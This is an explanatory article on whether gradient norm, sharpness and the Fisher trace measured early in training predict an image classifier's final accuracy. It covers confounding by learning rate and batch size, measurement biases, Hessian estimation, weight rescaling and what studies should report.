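# Do gradient norm and sharpness early in training predict how well an image classifier generalises?

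## What is measured early in training, and what it is meant to predict

An image classifier is a neural network that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck". Gradient norm and sharpness describe the network at one moment in its training. The gradient norm is the length of the gradient, the vector that the training procedure uses to calculate each change to the network. Sharpness measures how strongly the training loss, the network's average penalty on the pictures it learns from, curves around the network's current state. Several groups of researchers have reported that such measurements, taken in the first few passes through the training pictures, correlate with the finished network's accuracy. But the choice of learning rate and batch size affects both the early measurements and the final accuracy, so the measurements may provide little information beyond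 the settings themselves.

### Training a classifier

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, often millions of adjustable numbers, which form one long vector θ. For each picture the network outputs a probability for every label. The loss ℓ on one example is the penalty for a poor fit between those probabilities and the correct label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. The training loss is the average over all N training examples:

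L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

The gradient of L lists, for every weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. A short enough step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. Computing the gradient on the full training set at every step would be slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a random batch of examples:

θ ← θ − η · (average of ∇ℓᵢ(θ) over the B examples in the batch)

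The learning rate η multiplies the gradient in each update, and the batch size B is the number of examples over which that gradient is averaged. An epoch is one pass through the training set. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so an epoch takes 391 updates at B = 128. A configuration is a complete choice of such settings, and a run is one training of the network with those settings. Runs of the same configuration differ a little because the starting weights and the order of the images are random. Researchers call each random draw a seed.

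Training accuracy is the share of training images that the network labels correctly. Test accuracy is the share it labels correctly among images not used in training.

### The four measurements

In this section, gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i, and g is the average of all the gᵢ. The gradient norm ‖g‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of g, and it measures how steep the loss is at the current weights. Researchers compute it on the full training set, on one batch or on single examples. The results can differ widely because the gradients of different examples partly cancel when averaged.

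Gradient noise is the scatter behind that cancellation. Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020), in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, describe it by the covariance matrix

K = (1/N) Σᵢ (gᵢ − g)(gᵢ − g)ᵀ

whose trace Tr(K), the sum of its diagonal entries, is the mean squared distance between a single example's gradient and the average one. A batch gradient is correct on average but noisy, and its covariance is K/B, as McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, set out for batches much smaller than the dataset. It follows that

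mean of ‖batch gradient‖² = ‖g‖² + Tr(K)/B

If ‖g‖² is 1 and Tr(K) is 320, for example, the mean squared norm of the batch gradient is 11 for batches of 32 and 2 for batches of 320, at the same weights. A raw batch gradient norm therefore depends partly on the batch size.

Sharpness needs second derivatives. The Hessian H is the matrix with entries ∂²L/∂θⱼ∂θₖ, and its largest eigenvalue is

λmax = the largest value of vᵀHv over all vectors v of length 1

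which is the curvature of the loss in its most strongly curved direction. At a minimum, a move of length r in that direction raises the loss by about ½λmax r². With r = 0.1, a sharpness of 200 gives a rise of 1.0 and a sharpness of 20 a rise of 0.1. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, use the word strictly for λmax, and add that they claim no connection between it and generalisation. A network of 270,000 weights, small by current standards, has a Hessian with more than 70 billion entries, so in practice researchers estimate λmax without ever writing the matrix down.

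The last quantity, the Fisher trace, combines gradient size with curvature:

Tr(F) = average over images x, and over labels ŷ drawn from the network's own predictions, of ‖∇ℓ(x, ŷ)‖²

The trace of the Fisher information matrix, Tr(F), measures how much the predicted probabilities shift when the weights move slightly. It uses labels drawn from the network's own predictions rather than the true labels. An image that the network confidently misclassifies therefore adds little to Tr(F), even though its gradient under the true label is large. *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2021) reports that in image classification Tr(F) stays close to Tr(H), the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, throughout training.

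### Test accuracy and the generalisation gap

"Generalises well" can mean having high test accuracy or a small generalisation gap, which is the difference between performance on training and on test data. These two measures can rank the same networks in opposite orders. Suppose network A labels 99% of its training images and 90% of the test images correctly, while network B labels 88% and 86% correctly. The gap is 9 percentage points for A and only 2 for B, but A is the better classifier to use because it is more accurate on the test images. If every network in a comparison reaches 100% training accuracy, both measures give the same ranking.

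Much of the theory tries to predict the generalisation gap. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) define this as the error rate on the data distribution minus the error rate on the training sample, and they stop every run at the same training loss to make the comparison fair. Other papers measure the gap in cross-entropy. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) use the same term for a different quantity, the drop in test accuracy when large batches replace small ones.

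Measuring generalisation by test error or by the gap between training and test loss can lead to opposite conclusions. Balsubramani (2026), in *Exact information accounting for SGD methods*, trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer network with shortcut connections between layers, for 50 epochs with and without momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Momentum lowered the test error from 11.5% to about 9.1%. Plain SGD ended with much higher sharpness (960 to 1,097, against 158 to 202 with momentum) and the smallest gap in loss. Across these optimisers, lower sharpness went with better test accuracy but a larger gap.

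### Why anyone expected a link

Training can end in many different solutions, and solutions with the same low training error can differ in test accuracy. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, trained networks on 10,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images mixed with varying numbers of randomly labelled ones. Every network reached zero error on the correctly labelled images, yet test error rose with the number of random labels. Some property of the solution other than low training error must therefore account for the difference.

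Keskar and colleagues' large-batch study revived the idea that flat minima generalise better, which they trace to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997). Around a flat minimum, the loss varies slowly over a fairly large neighbourhood, so rounding the weights to a few digits changes the loss little. By the principle of minimum description length, a model that takes fewer bits to write down should generalise better. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) describes the other premise the explanation needs, that gradient descent favours minima of large volume, which are the flat ones.

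A more direct argument concerns the shift from training data to test data, and *ZENITH* (2026) puts it as an inequality. Assume that the test loss has the same shape as the training loss but sits a small displacement Δθ away. At a training minimum the gradient is zero, so only the curvature term of the expansion remains:

test loss − training loss ≈ ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ ≤ ½ λmax ‖Δθ‖²

The smaller λmax is, the less the displacement Δθ can raise the loss. But the bound ranks networks by sharpness only if Δθ has about the same length for all of them, which the derivation does not guarantee.

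Rescaling a network's weights can also make λmax arbitrarily large without changing test accuracy. In a network built from ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones to zero, one can multiply the weights of one layer by a positive number and divide those of the next by the same number, and the network still computes the same function. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2023), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, accept that high sharpness therefore cannot by itself cause bad generalisation. They also note that ordinary training may never produce such unevenly scaled weights, so λmax could still be a useful predictor in practice.

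All of this concerns the end of training. Researchers measure early because of separate evidence that the first epochs settle which solution a run will reach. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end with different random image orders. They then measured the error along the straight line between the two final sets of weights. When they copied ResNet-20 at the start, the error in between rose to the level of random guessing. When they copied it after 2,000 steps, about five epochs and 3% of training, the error no longer rose. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a far larger photograph collection, this took until epoch 18, or 20% of training. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the experiment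 with a deeper network on CIFAR-100 and again found that the copies could be made early without the error rising between them. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed all randomness from the training of the two copies and changed as little as a single weight in one of them. This reliably sent the copies to different minima when done early in training, but not when done later.

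Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) measured accuracy itself in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*. They blurred the CIFAR-10 images at the start of training and then continued for 160 epochs on clear ones. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error stayed high, up to three times the normal figure.

This evidence only suggests that early training can forecast final accuracy. Frankle and colleagues' standard ResNet-20 reached 91.7% from three different random starting points, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so runs that start differently can finish with nearly the same accuracy. We can know that a run has settled on a region early without knowing how good that region is. Achille and colleagues did change the final accuracy, but they did it by corrupting the data for dozens of epochs, which is far harsher than using a poor learning rate.

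### Three separate questions

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues report that the Fisher trace early in training correlates with final accuracy across configurations with different learning rates and batch sizes. A scatter plot with one point per configuration is enough to show whether such a correlation exists.

An early measurement such as gradient norm or sharpness gives incremental prediction if it improves a forecast made from what is already known. The person running the experiment knows the learning rate and batch size before training starts and gets the loss curve without extra work. In *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026) explain that this matters in practice because large searches over configurations spend most of their computing time on runs that were effectively doomed within a few epochs. They test whether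 gradient and weight statistics improve predictions made from the loss and accuracy curves that most people already record.

Testing whether changing the measured quantity changes accuracy requires an intervention, such as adding a penalty on the gradient norm to the loss. Jiang and colleagues warn that a failure to improve accuracy would be hard to interpret. The penalty may make the loss harder to minimise, or SGD may already have been keeping the quantity low without it.

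A yes to one of these questions does not carry over to the others.

### An invented example

The figures below are invented. Someone trains the same network six times, three times at a low learning rate and three at a high one, and measures sharpness early in each run.

| Learning rate | Early sharpness | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 190 | 70% |
| Low | 200 | 71% |
| Low | 210 | 70% |
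| High | 18 | 75% |
| High | 20 | 76% |
| High | 22 | 75% |

Across all six runs, the correlation between sharpness and accuracy is −0.98, but within each learning rate it is exactly zero. Learning rate alone accounts for 97% of the variance in accuracy, and sharpness alone accounts for 96%. A linear forecast that uses both still accounts for 97%, so sharpness predicts accuracy across these runs but does not improve the forecast once the learning rate is known.

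The sharpness values are realistic. Cohen and colleagues found that gradient descent on the full training set keeps sharpness near 2/η, where η is the learning rate. This is 200 at a learning rate of 0.01 and 20 at 0.1. With 2/η at 200, *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports a sharpness of 207.8 for the full training set and 190.8 for batches of 50.

The pattern also occurs in real networks, though these measurements come from the end of training. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025), raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.01 made ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 much flatter and more accurate. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) uses a different, Fisher-based measure of sharpness on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. This measure fell from about 73,000 to 168 as the learning rate rose from 0.001 to 0.05,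 and accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.5%. However, each setting was run with one seed, and on CIFAR-10 the highest learning rate, 0.1, gave low sharpness but poor accuracy.

Balsubramani's ResNet-20 runs are the closest match to the invented table, but they vary batch size instead of learning rate and measure the generalisation gap instead of accuracy. Runs with batches of 8,192 ended with a sharpness (λmax) of 613 and a gap of 0.399 in cross-entropy, compared with 94 and 0.229 for batches of 32. Across 20 seeds at a single batch size, sharpness and gap showed no correlation, but a test with so few runs would miss a true correlation of 0.6 one time in five. There was also little variation to predict, since the standard deviation of test error between seeds was 16 images in 10,000, less than the 26 that the finite size of the test set would produce for a single network.

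### Confounder or mediator

Two mechanisms could produce the invented table. In the first, the learning rate is a confounder. A high rate lowers sharpness and separately raises accuracy, so forcing sharpness down at a fixed learning rate would not improve accuracy. In the second, sharpness is a mediator. A high rate lowers sharpness, and the lower sharpness raises accuracy. Jiang and colleagues draw the same distinction and point out that a study that varies only one or two settings is especially likely to mistake a confounder for a mediator.

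The zero correlation within each learning rate does not prove confounding, because three runs could easily hide a real effect of sharpness. Between the two groups, accuracy rises by 5 points as sharpness falls by 180. If sharpness caused that whole difference and its effect were linear, the spread from 190 to 210 would change accuracy by only about half a point. Accuracy in the table varies by a full point from run to run for other reasons.

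Sharpness could mediate the learning rate's effect on accuracy even if measuring it does not improve a forecast based on the learning rate. If the learning rate determined sharpness exactly, measuring sharpness would add no information, even if sharpness were the sole cause of the higher accuracy. To tell whether the learning rate acts through sharpness or by another mechanism, an experimenter has to change sharpness while holding the learning rate fixed.

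## How to measure gradient size and curvature while a network trains

An early measurement can differ between two runs because the networks differ or because the measuring procedure affects them differently. The result depends on the batch size used for the measurement, the labels, when the measurement is taken and the scale of the weights. Several of these vary with the learning rate and batch size used in training, so a careless procedure can create a false correlation with final accuracy or hide a real one.

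### Batch size

The formula for the mean squared norm of a batch gradient comes from splitting that gradient into two parts. Write the average gradient of B randomly chosen examples as g_B = g + e, where e is the sampling error. Then

‖g_B‖² = ‖g‖² + 2g·e + ‖e‖²

The error averages to zero over random batches, so the middle term drops out. The last term is 1/B² times the sum of all products (gᵢ − g)·(gⱼ − g) within the batch. Products of two different, independently chosen examples also average to zero. That leaves B products of an example with itself, each with average Tr(K), so

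E‖g_B‖² = ‖g‖² + Tr(K)/B

where E means the average over random batches. Suppose ‖g‖² = 1 and Tr(K) = 100. An experimenter will measure 11 on average with batches of 10 and 1.1 with batches of 1,000, on the same network with the same weights. (Most training code uses each image once per epoch, which changes 1/B to roughly 1/B − 1/N. For CIFAR-10 this lowers the noise term by 0.3% at B = 128 and by 16% at B = 8,192.)

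If a researcher varies the batch size and records the gradient norm on each run's own training batches, smaller batches will tend to give larger norms because their gradients contain more sampling noise. If smaller batches also lead to better test accuracy, large early gradients will appear to predict high accuracy, even if the full gradient is the same in every run.

The same bias can reverse a real effect. Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with different batch sizes, but always measured the gradient noise with batches of 128. The trace of the covariance of those batch gradients peaked at 5.56 when the training batch size was 10 and at 10.86 when it was 100. Measuring each run with its own batch size would have given about 71 and 14 by the 1/B rule, reversing the ranking.

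McCandlish and colleagues give a correction that uses two batch sizes. If g_small and g_big are the gradients of batches of size B_small and B_big, then

‖g‖² ≈ (B_big‖g_big‖² − B_small‖g_small‖²) / (B_big − B_small)

Tr(K) ≈ (‖g_small‖² − ‖g_big‖²) / (1/B_small − 1/B_big)

With the readings above, the first line gives (1,000 × 1.1 − 10 × 11)/990 = 1 and the second gives 9.9/0.099 = 100. When several processors each handle part of a batch, measuring both norms takes almost no extra computation, because one uses the gradients before the processors average them and the other uses the average.

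The formulas are exact only on average, and the subtraction magnifies random error. With batches of 10 and 20, the expected readings are 11 and 6. If the second reading comes out at 6.6, the estimate of ‖g‖² is 2.2; if it comes out at 5.4, the estimate is −0.2, which is impossible for a squared length. McCandlish and colleagues therefore average both estimates over many training steps. *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (Gray, Tiwari and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which a smaller B_small always gave less uncertainty for the same number of processed examples, while B_big made no difference. The best choice is therefore B_small = 1, which means using the gradients of single examples. Programmers who extract these gradients from an averaged batch loss must multiply each squared norm by B², because averaging divides every gradient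 by B.

The ratio Tr(K)/‖g‖², called the gradient noise scale, is the batch size at which noise and signal contribute equally to the squared norm. It is 100 in the example. McCandlish and colleagues measured about 400 for a 32-layer residual network early in CIFAR-10 training, and about 2,000 on average over the whole run. At those values, the squared norm of a batch of 128 is roughly 4 and 17 times the true ‖g‖², so an uncorrected gradient norm from ordinary training mostly measures noise.

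The noise scale still depends on the training configuration after correction for batch size. McCandlish and colleagues lowered the ratio η/B sixteenfold for half an epoch while training on photographs of house numbers. The noise scale rose about sixteenfold, then returned to roughly its old value when they restored the settings. They attribute this to larger steps keeping the weights further from the minimum, where the full gradient is larger relative to the noise. Gray and colleagues repeated the test on a language model with 111 million weights and found that the noise scale responded as predicted to the learning rate but not to the batch size. The noise scale has also proved unreliable for its original purpose, choosing a batch size. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, report that for language models the noise scale was several orders of magnitude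 below the largest batch size that did not harm training.

Here the learning rate produces a real difference between the networks, so the measurement should not be corrected to remove it. The analysis has to account for it by comparing runs with the same learning rate.

### True labels or the network's own

The Fisher trace uses labels drawn from the network's predictions. Many papers use the true training labels instead and call the result the "empirical Fisher". A small example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a network has two classes, truck and frog, and one output z, which gives the probability of "truck" as p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If z depends linearly on the weights, with a gradient of length 1, the squared gradient norm of the loss is (1 − p)² when the label is "truck" and p² when it is "frog".

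For a picture of a truck to which the network gives p = 0.01, the true label yields 0.98. Labels drawn from the network are "frog" 99 times in 100, and the average is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p) = 0.0099

which is a hundred times smaller. The second derivative of the loss with respect to z is also p(1 − p), whichever label is correct. In this example the Fisher trace is therefore exactly the curvature, while the version with true labels measures how wrong the network is.

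*Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) argues that the empirical Fisher does not generally capture curvature. With cross-entropy loss, the Fisher matrix equals the Gauss–Newton matrix, which is the Hessian without the part that comes from the curvature of the network's outputs as functions of the weights. That part shrinks as the training errors shrink and vanishes when the fit is perfect, so the Fisher matrix approaches the Hessian. The empirical Fisher is not guaranteed to do so. Despite its name, it is not a sample-based estimate of the Fisher matrix, because it uses the training labels instead of labels drawn from the network's predicted distribution.

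The trace of the empirical Fisher is the squared gradient norm of a single training example, averaged over examples, which equals ‖g‖² + Tr(K). In the running example it is 101, of which 100 is gradient noise. It measures gradient size, even when it is reported as curvature. The name is also ambiguous. Kunstner and colleagues note that statisticians often use "empirical Fisher" for the version with labels drawn from the model, and that some machine-learning papers call the version with true labels "the Fisher".

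Kunstner and colleagues' guarantee is weakest early in training, when errors are large. The case for treating Tr(F) as a measure of curvature in that period rests on experiments, such as Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues' comparison of Tr(F) with Tr(H). Their Tr(F) was smaller than Tr(H) because they computed it from batch-averaged gradients.

The size of that reduction follows from the argument used for the gradient norm. For one image, the gradient averaged over model-drawn labels is exactly zero:

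Σ_y p(y) ∇(−log p(y)) = −Σ_y ∇p(y) = −∇(1) = 0

because the probabilities always sum to 1. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, a 2024 textbook treatment, uses this fact together with the independence of the sampled labels to show that products between different examples average to zero. Only the B squared norms remain, each divided by B²:

E‖(1/B) Σᵢ ∇ℓ(xᵢ, ŷᵢ)‖² = Tr(F)/B

Multiplying the squared norm of the averaged gradient by the batch size B recovers the Fisher trace. *Sophia* (2023), which introduces an optimiser for language models, uses the same identity to estimate curvature because standard software returns only the averaged gradient, not the gradient for each example. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) proves a version for batches split into groups.

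Omitting the factor of B doesn't affect comparisons between runs if every run uses the same measurement batch. If each run uses its own training batch, a network measured with B = 700 will appear to have a seventh of the Fisher trace of an identical network measured with B = 100. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues avoided this problem when they tested early Tr(F) against accuracy by using the norms of single-example gradients, with 5,000 images for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 2,500 for ImageNet.

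Drawing labels at random also makes the estimate noisy once a network becomes confident. In the two-class example with p = 0.99, a drawn label gives 0.0001 in 99 cases out of 100 and 0.98 in the other, so the rare draws supply nearly all of the average. When there are few classes, one can avoid sampling by adding up the values for all the labels, weighted by their probabilities. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* sums over every class this way, on a small random subset of the training images.

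### Estimating the Hessian without writing it down

Software can multiply the Hessian by a vector v without storing the Hessian. It computes the gradient, takes its dot product with v, and differentiates the result, which gives Hv. *Cockpit* (Schneider, Dangel and Hennig, 2021) reports that the computation needed for one such product is proportional to that needed for one gradient.

Power iteration uses these products to find λmax. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it by H, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each round multiplies the vector's component along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue, so the component with the largest eigenvalue comes to dominate. This happens faster when the second-largest eigenvalue is much smaller than the largest. If the two are 200 and 100, seven rounds reduce the second component, relative to the first, to under 1% of its starting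 value. If they are 200 and 190, it takes 90 rounds. The method finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which may be negative, so one must check that vᵀHv is positive for the final vector v. The Lanczos algorithm usually needs fewer products because it uses information from all the earlier ones instead of keeping only the last vector.

Hutchinson's estimator approximates the trace of the Hessian H by averaging zᵀHz over random vectors z. The entries of z are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, so products of different entries average to 0 and squares average to 1, and zᵀHz averages to the sum of the diagonal entries of H, which is the trace. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues used 30 vectors with normally distributed entries. The standard error of the resulting average is √(2Σλ²/30), where the sum runs over all eigenvalues λ of H. If H has a trace of 1,000, made up of one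 eigenvalue of 200 and thousands of tiny ones, the standard error is about 52, or 5% of the trace.

Most researchers save time by computing the Hessian on a subset of the training data. This leaves the trace correct on average but tends to make λmax too large. Suppose half the images produce a curvature of 200 in one direction and none in a second, and the other half do the reverse. The full training set has a curvature of 100 in both directions, so its λmax is 100, but either half alone gives 200. More generally, the curvature along the full set's sharpest direction is correct on average across subsets, but each subset's own sharpest direction is at least as curved as that one. This error tends to grow as the subset gets smaller.

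Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues used about 5% of CIFAR-10, or 2,500 images, relying on earlier evidence that this approximates the largest eigenvalues well. Using each run's training batch is riskier, because batches of 10 will tend to make a network look sharper than batches of 1,000 will. In the break-even experiments, small-batch training led to lower sharpness, and this error works in the opposite direction. (The curvature of training batches matters in its own right for the stability of SGD, under the name batch sharpness, but it is a different quantity from λmax of the full training loss.)

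Cockpit, a PyTorch monitoring tool built by Schneider and colleagues, records about a dozen quantities as a network trains, including gradient norms, the Hessian trace and λmax. They timed it on a small CIFAR-10 network. The full set of quantities, the only one that includes λmax, made training 21 times slower when updated at every step, but only 1.3 times slower when updated at every 64th step. Updating once per epoch added almost no time. To save computation, Cockpit takes its readings from the current training batch, so its gradient norm and λmax have the batch-size biases described above. These biases do little harm when debugging one run, but they matter when comparing runs with different batch sizes.

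Large models make λmax harder to measure. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) report that iterative methods can need hundreds of Hessian–vector products and sometimes fail to converge. The fastest code for attention, the main operation in transformer networks, often does not support the second differentiation, so *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) switches to a different attention routine to measure curvature.

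Kalra and colleagues use critical sharpness, which takes less compute to measure. They take the update the optimiser is about to make and find the smallest learning rate, η_c, at which it would raise the loss. Critical sharpness is 2/η_c. To find η_c, they double or halve a trial learning rate until they have bracketed it, then repeatedly halve the bracket. This requires only five or six evaluations of the loss and no second derivatives, so they could apply it to a language model with 7 billion weights.

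For full-batch gradient descent, if the loss is close to quadratic, critical sharpness is a weighted average of the Hessian's eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue's weight is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies along the corresponding eigenvector. If 10% of the squared length lies along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 200 and the rest along eigenvectors with eigenvalue 10, critical sharpness is 29, although λmax is 200.

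The difference between λmax and critical sharpness matters most early in training. Kalra and colleagues trained a simple network on CIFAR-10, using the full training set at each step. λmax rose steadily towards 2/η, while critical sharpness stayed almost flat at first and then jumped. With smaller batches, both rose from the beginning. Swapping one measure for the other in the first epochs of full-batch training could therefore rank the runs differently.

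### Batch normalisation, augmentation and dropout

Some parts of a network behave differently in training mode and evaluation mode, so anyone measuring gradients or curvature has to choose one. Batch normalisation, for example, shifts and rescales the signals inside a network. It uses the mean and standard deviation of the current batch in training mode, and stored averages from earlier batches in evaluation mode.

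With batch normalisation in training mode, one image's gradient depends on the other images in the batch. If labels are drawn from the model's predictions, the products of different examples' gradients still average to zero, but the remaining terms no longer give the Fisher trace for single images. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues used evaluation mode because a single image has no batch variance to normalise by. This makes the trace well defined, but for a slightly different function from the one being trained. The mismatch is likely to be largest early in training, when the weights change quickly and the stored averages lag behind.

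Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues found that Tr(F) explodes at initialisation in networks with batch normalisation, so in their penalty experiments they began measuring it after one epoch. When they compared early Tr(F) with accuracy, they used networks without batch normalisation.

Data augmentation, such as randomly flipping or cropping images, adds a second source of gradient noise, because the same image gives a different gradient each time. It also usually keeps the training loss higher. If augmentation varies between configurations, measuring every run on the same unmodified images separates augmentation's effect on the weights from its effect on the measurement.

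Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each step. If it stays on during power iteration, each round multiplies by a different Hessian, so the procedure does not converge to a single eigenvalue. The experimenter must either turn dropout off or keep the same units switched off in every round.

Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, also affects the measurement if the code includes it in the loss. A penalty of (γ/2)‖θ‖² adds γ to every eigenvalue. With γ = 0.0001, this barely changes λmax, but it adds 27 to the trace in a network of 270,000 weights. For comparison, peak Fisher traces ranged from about 20 to 150 in Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues' penalty experiments.

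### When to measure

Two runs at the same step may have processed very different amounts of data if their batch sizes differ. On CIFAR-10, step 500 is the end of the first epoch for batches of 100 and the end of the fifth for batches of 500. Comparing at the same epoch equalises the data but not the number of weight updates. After two epochs, the run with batches of 100 has made 1,000 updates and the other only 200.

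Even with equal batch sizes, runs progress at different speeds. In the invented figures below, the fast run has a high learning rate and the slow run a low one.

| Epoch | Fast run: loss | Fast run: sharpness | Slow run: loss | Slow run: sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 15 | 2.1 | 8 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 20 | 1.9 | 14 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 18 | 1.5 | 60 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 16 | 1.2 | 80 |

At epoch 2 the fast run is sharper (20 versus 14). At a training loss of 1.2 the slow run is sharper (80 versus 20), and it also has the higher peak sharpness. If the fast run ends with better test accuracy, measuring at epoch 2 will suggest that higher sharpness predicts better generalisation, while measuring at equal loss will suggest the opposite.

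Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues took their measurements when the training loss reached a fixed value, which was 1.2 for CIFAR-10 and 3.5 for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Random guessing gives a loss of 2.3 on ten classes, 4.6 on a hundred and 6.9 on a thousand. They chose these thresholds to fall roughly where Tr(F) peaks, and their runs reached them after 2 to 7 epochs.

Measuring runs at equal loss removes differences in progress, but runs can take different amounts of time to reach that loss. If one run takes seven epochs and another takes two, that difference is informative about the runs and is available without measuring any gradients. A fair test of whether gradient norm and sharpness improve a forecast has to compare it with a forecast that uses the loss curve up to the same point, including the time taken to get there.

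Peak values need no threshold, but they depend on how often one measures. Frequent readings make it more likely that random error produces a high maximum, while sparse readings can miss a short spike. To check whether high learning rates might cause a brief explosion of Tr(F) that earlier studies had overlooked, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues computed Tr(F) at every step for two learning rates, using 128 random images each time. Tr(F) in the run with the high learning rate never came near the peak of the other run. Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues also compared peaks, and marked the epoch at which each run first passed a chosen training accuracy to show that training speed did not explain the differences.

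Measuring once per epoch can miss changes at the start of training. When Schneider and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-100, the largest Hessian eigenvalue fell clearly over about the first 100 steps, while the loss and gradient norm barely changed. They suggest spacing measurements logarithmically, with many at the start and fewer later.

Later in training, as the network becomes confident about its training images, the curvature of cross-entropy shrinks towards zero, and λmax shrinks with it, as Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues note. In the two-class example, the curvature with respect to z is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5, about 0.01 at p = 0.99 and 0.001 at p = 0.999. This fall has little to do with flat regions, so a run that fits its training data sooner can look flatter at a given epoch simply because it is further along.

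### Rescaled weights

The rescaling problem affects λmax even when it is measured at the perfect time and without noise. Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *BN-invariant Sharpness Regularizes the Training Model to Better Generalization*, credit Dinh and colleagues with proving in 2017 that sharpness is ambiguous for ReLU networks.

The smallest case has two layers with one weight each. The network computes w₂ · max(0, w₁x). For a single training example with input 1 and target 1, use the squared loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², with both weights positive. Every pair of weights whose product is 1 fits perfectly and computes the same function for all inputs. The Hessian at such a point is

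H = [ w₂²  1 ; 1  w₁² ]

with eigenvalues w₁² + w₂² and 0. For w₁ = w₂ = 1, λmax is 2. For w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1 it is 100.01, and for w₁ = 100 and w₂ = 0.01 it is just over 10,000.

Gradient norms have the same weakness. Away from the minimum, the squared gradient norm in this example is (w₁w₂ − 1)²(w₁² + w₂²), which also grows when one weight is large and the other small.

Magnitude-aware sharpness, usually called adaptive sharpness, measures how the loss responds when each weight changes in proportion to its own size. The simplest version multiplies each entry of the Hessian by the absolute values of the two corresponding weights, giving |wⱼ| Hⱼₖ |wₖ|. In the example, every entry becomes 1 and the largest eigenvalue is 2, however the product is divided between the layers. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) uses a magnitude-adjusted Hessian by default.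 It also measures how much the loss rises under random weight changes of finite size, because this rise and the curvature at a single point can differ substantially in how well they explain generalisation.

Batch normalisation makes rescaling a practical concern. If one doubles the weights that feed into a batch-normalised unit, the division by the standard deviation cancels the change. The function stays the same, but the gradient with respect to those weights halves and the curvature falls to a quarter. Ordinary training changes the length of such weights. Because their length does not affect the loss, the gradient is at right angles to them, and a plain SGD step without weight decay always makes them longer:

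‖θ_new‖² = ‖θ‖² + η²‖g_B‖²

A high learning rate can make these weights grow faster and so lower the raw sharpness, without a matching change in what the network computes. Yi and colleagues show that sharpness measured within a fixed distance of the weights has the same fault. Shrinking the weights enough brings the point where the whole layer is zero within that distance, and at that point the network ignores its input. Their own measure scales the distance with the length of the weights, and they prove that rescaling the weights does not change the measure.

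Adjusting for magnitude only partly solves the problem, because confidence still affects the result. If a final weight alone determines z, and z = 3 for a correctly classified image, the magnitude-aware curvature p(1 − p)z² is 0.41. Doubling the weight raises z to 6 and changes no predicted label, but the curvature drops to 0.09. Experiments are needed to determine whether adaptive sharpness predicts test accuracy.

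### What a study should report

A paper that compares early measurements across runs should allow a reader to reconstruct each number. That requires:

- the formula, including which labels it uses, whether it squares the norm and whether the loss includes weight decay;
- the number of images, and whether every run used the same ones in batches of the same size;
- the mode of batch normalisation and dropout, and any augmentation;
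- the estimator, with its number of iterations or random vectors and some check that it converged;
- the step, epoch and training loss at each reading, together with the length of the weights in each layer.

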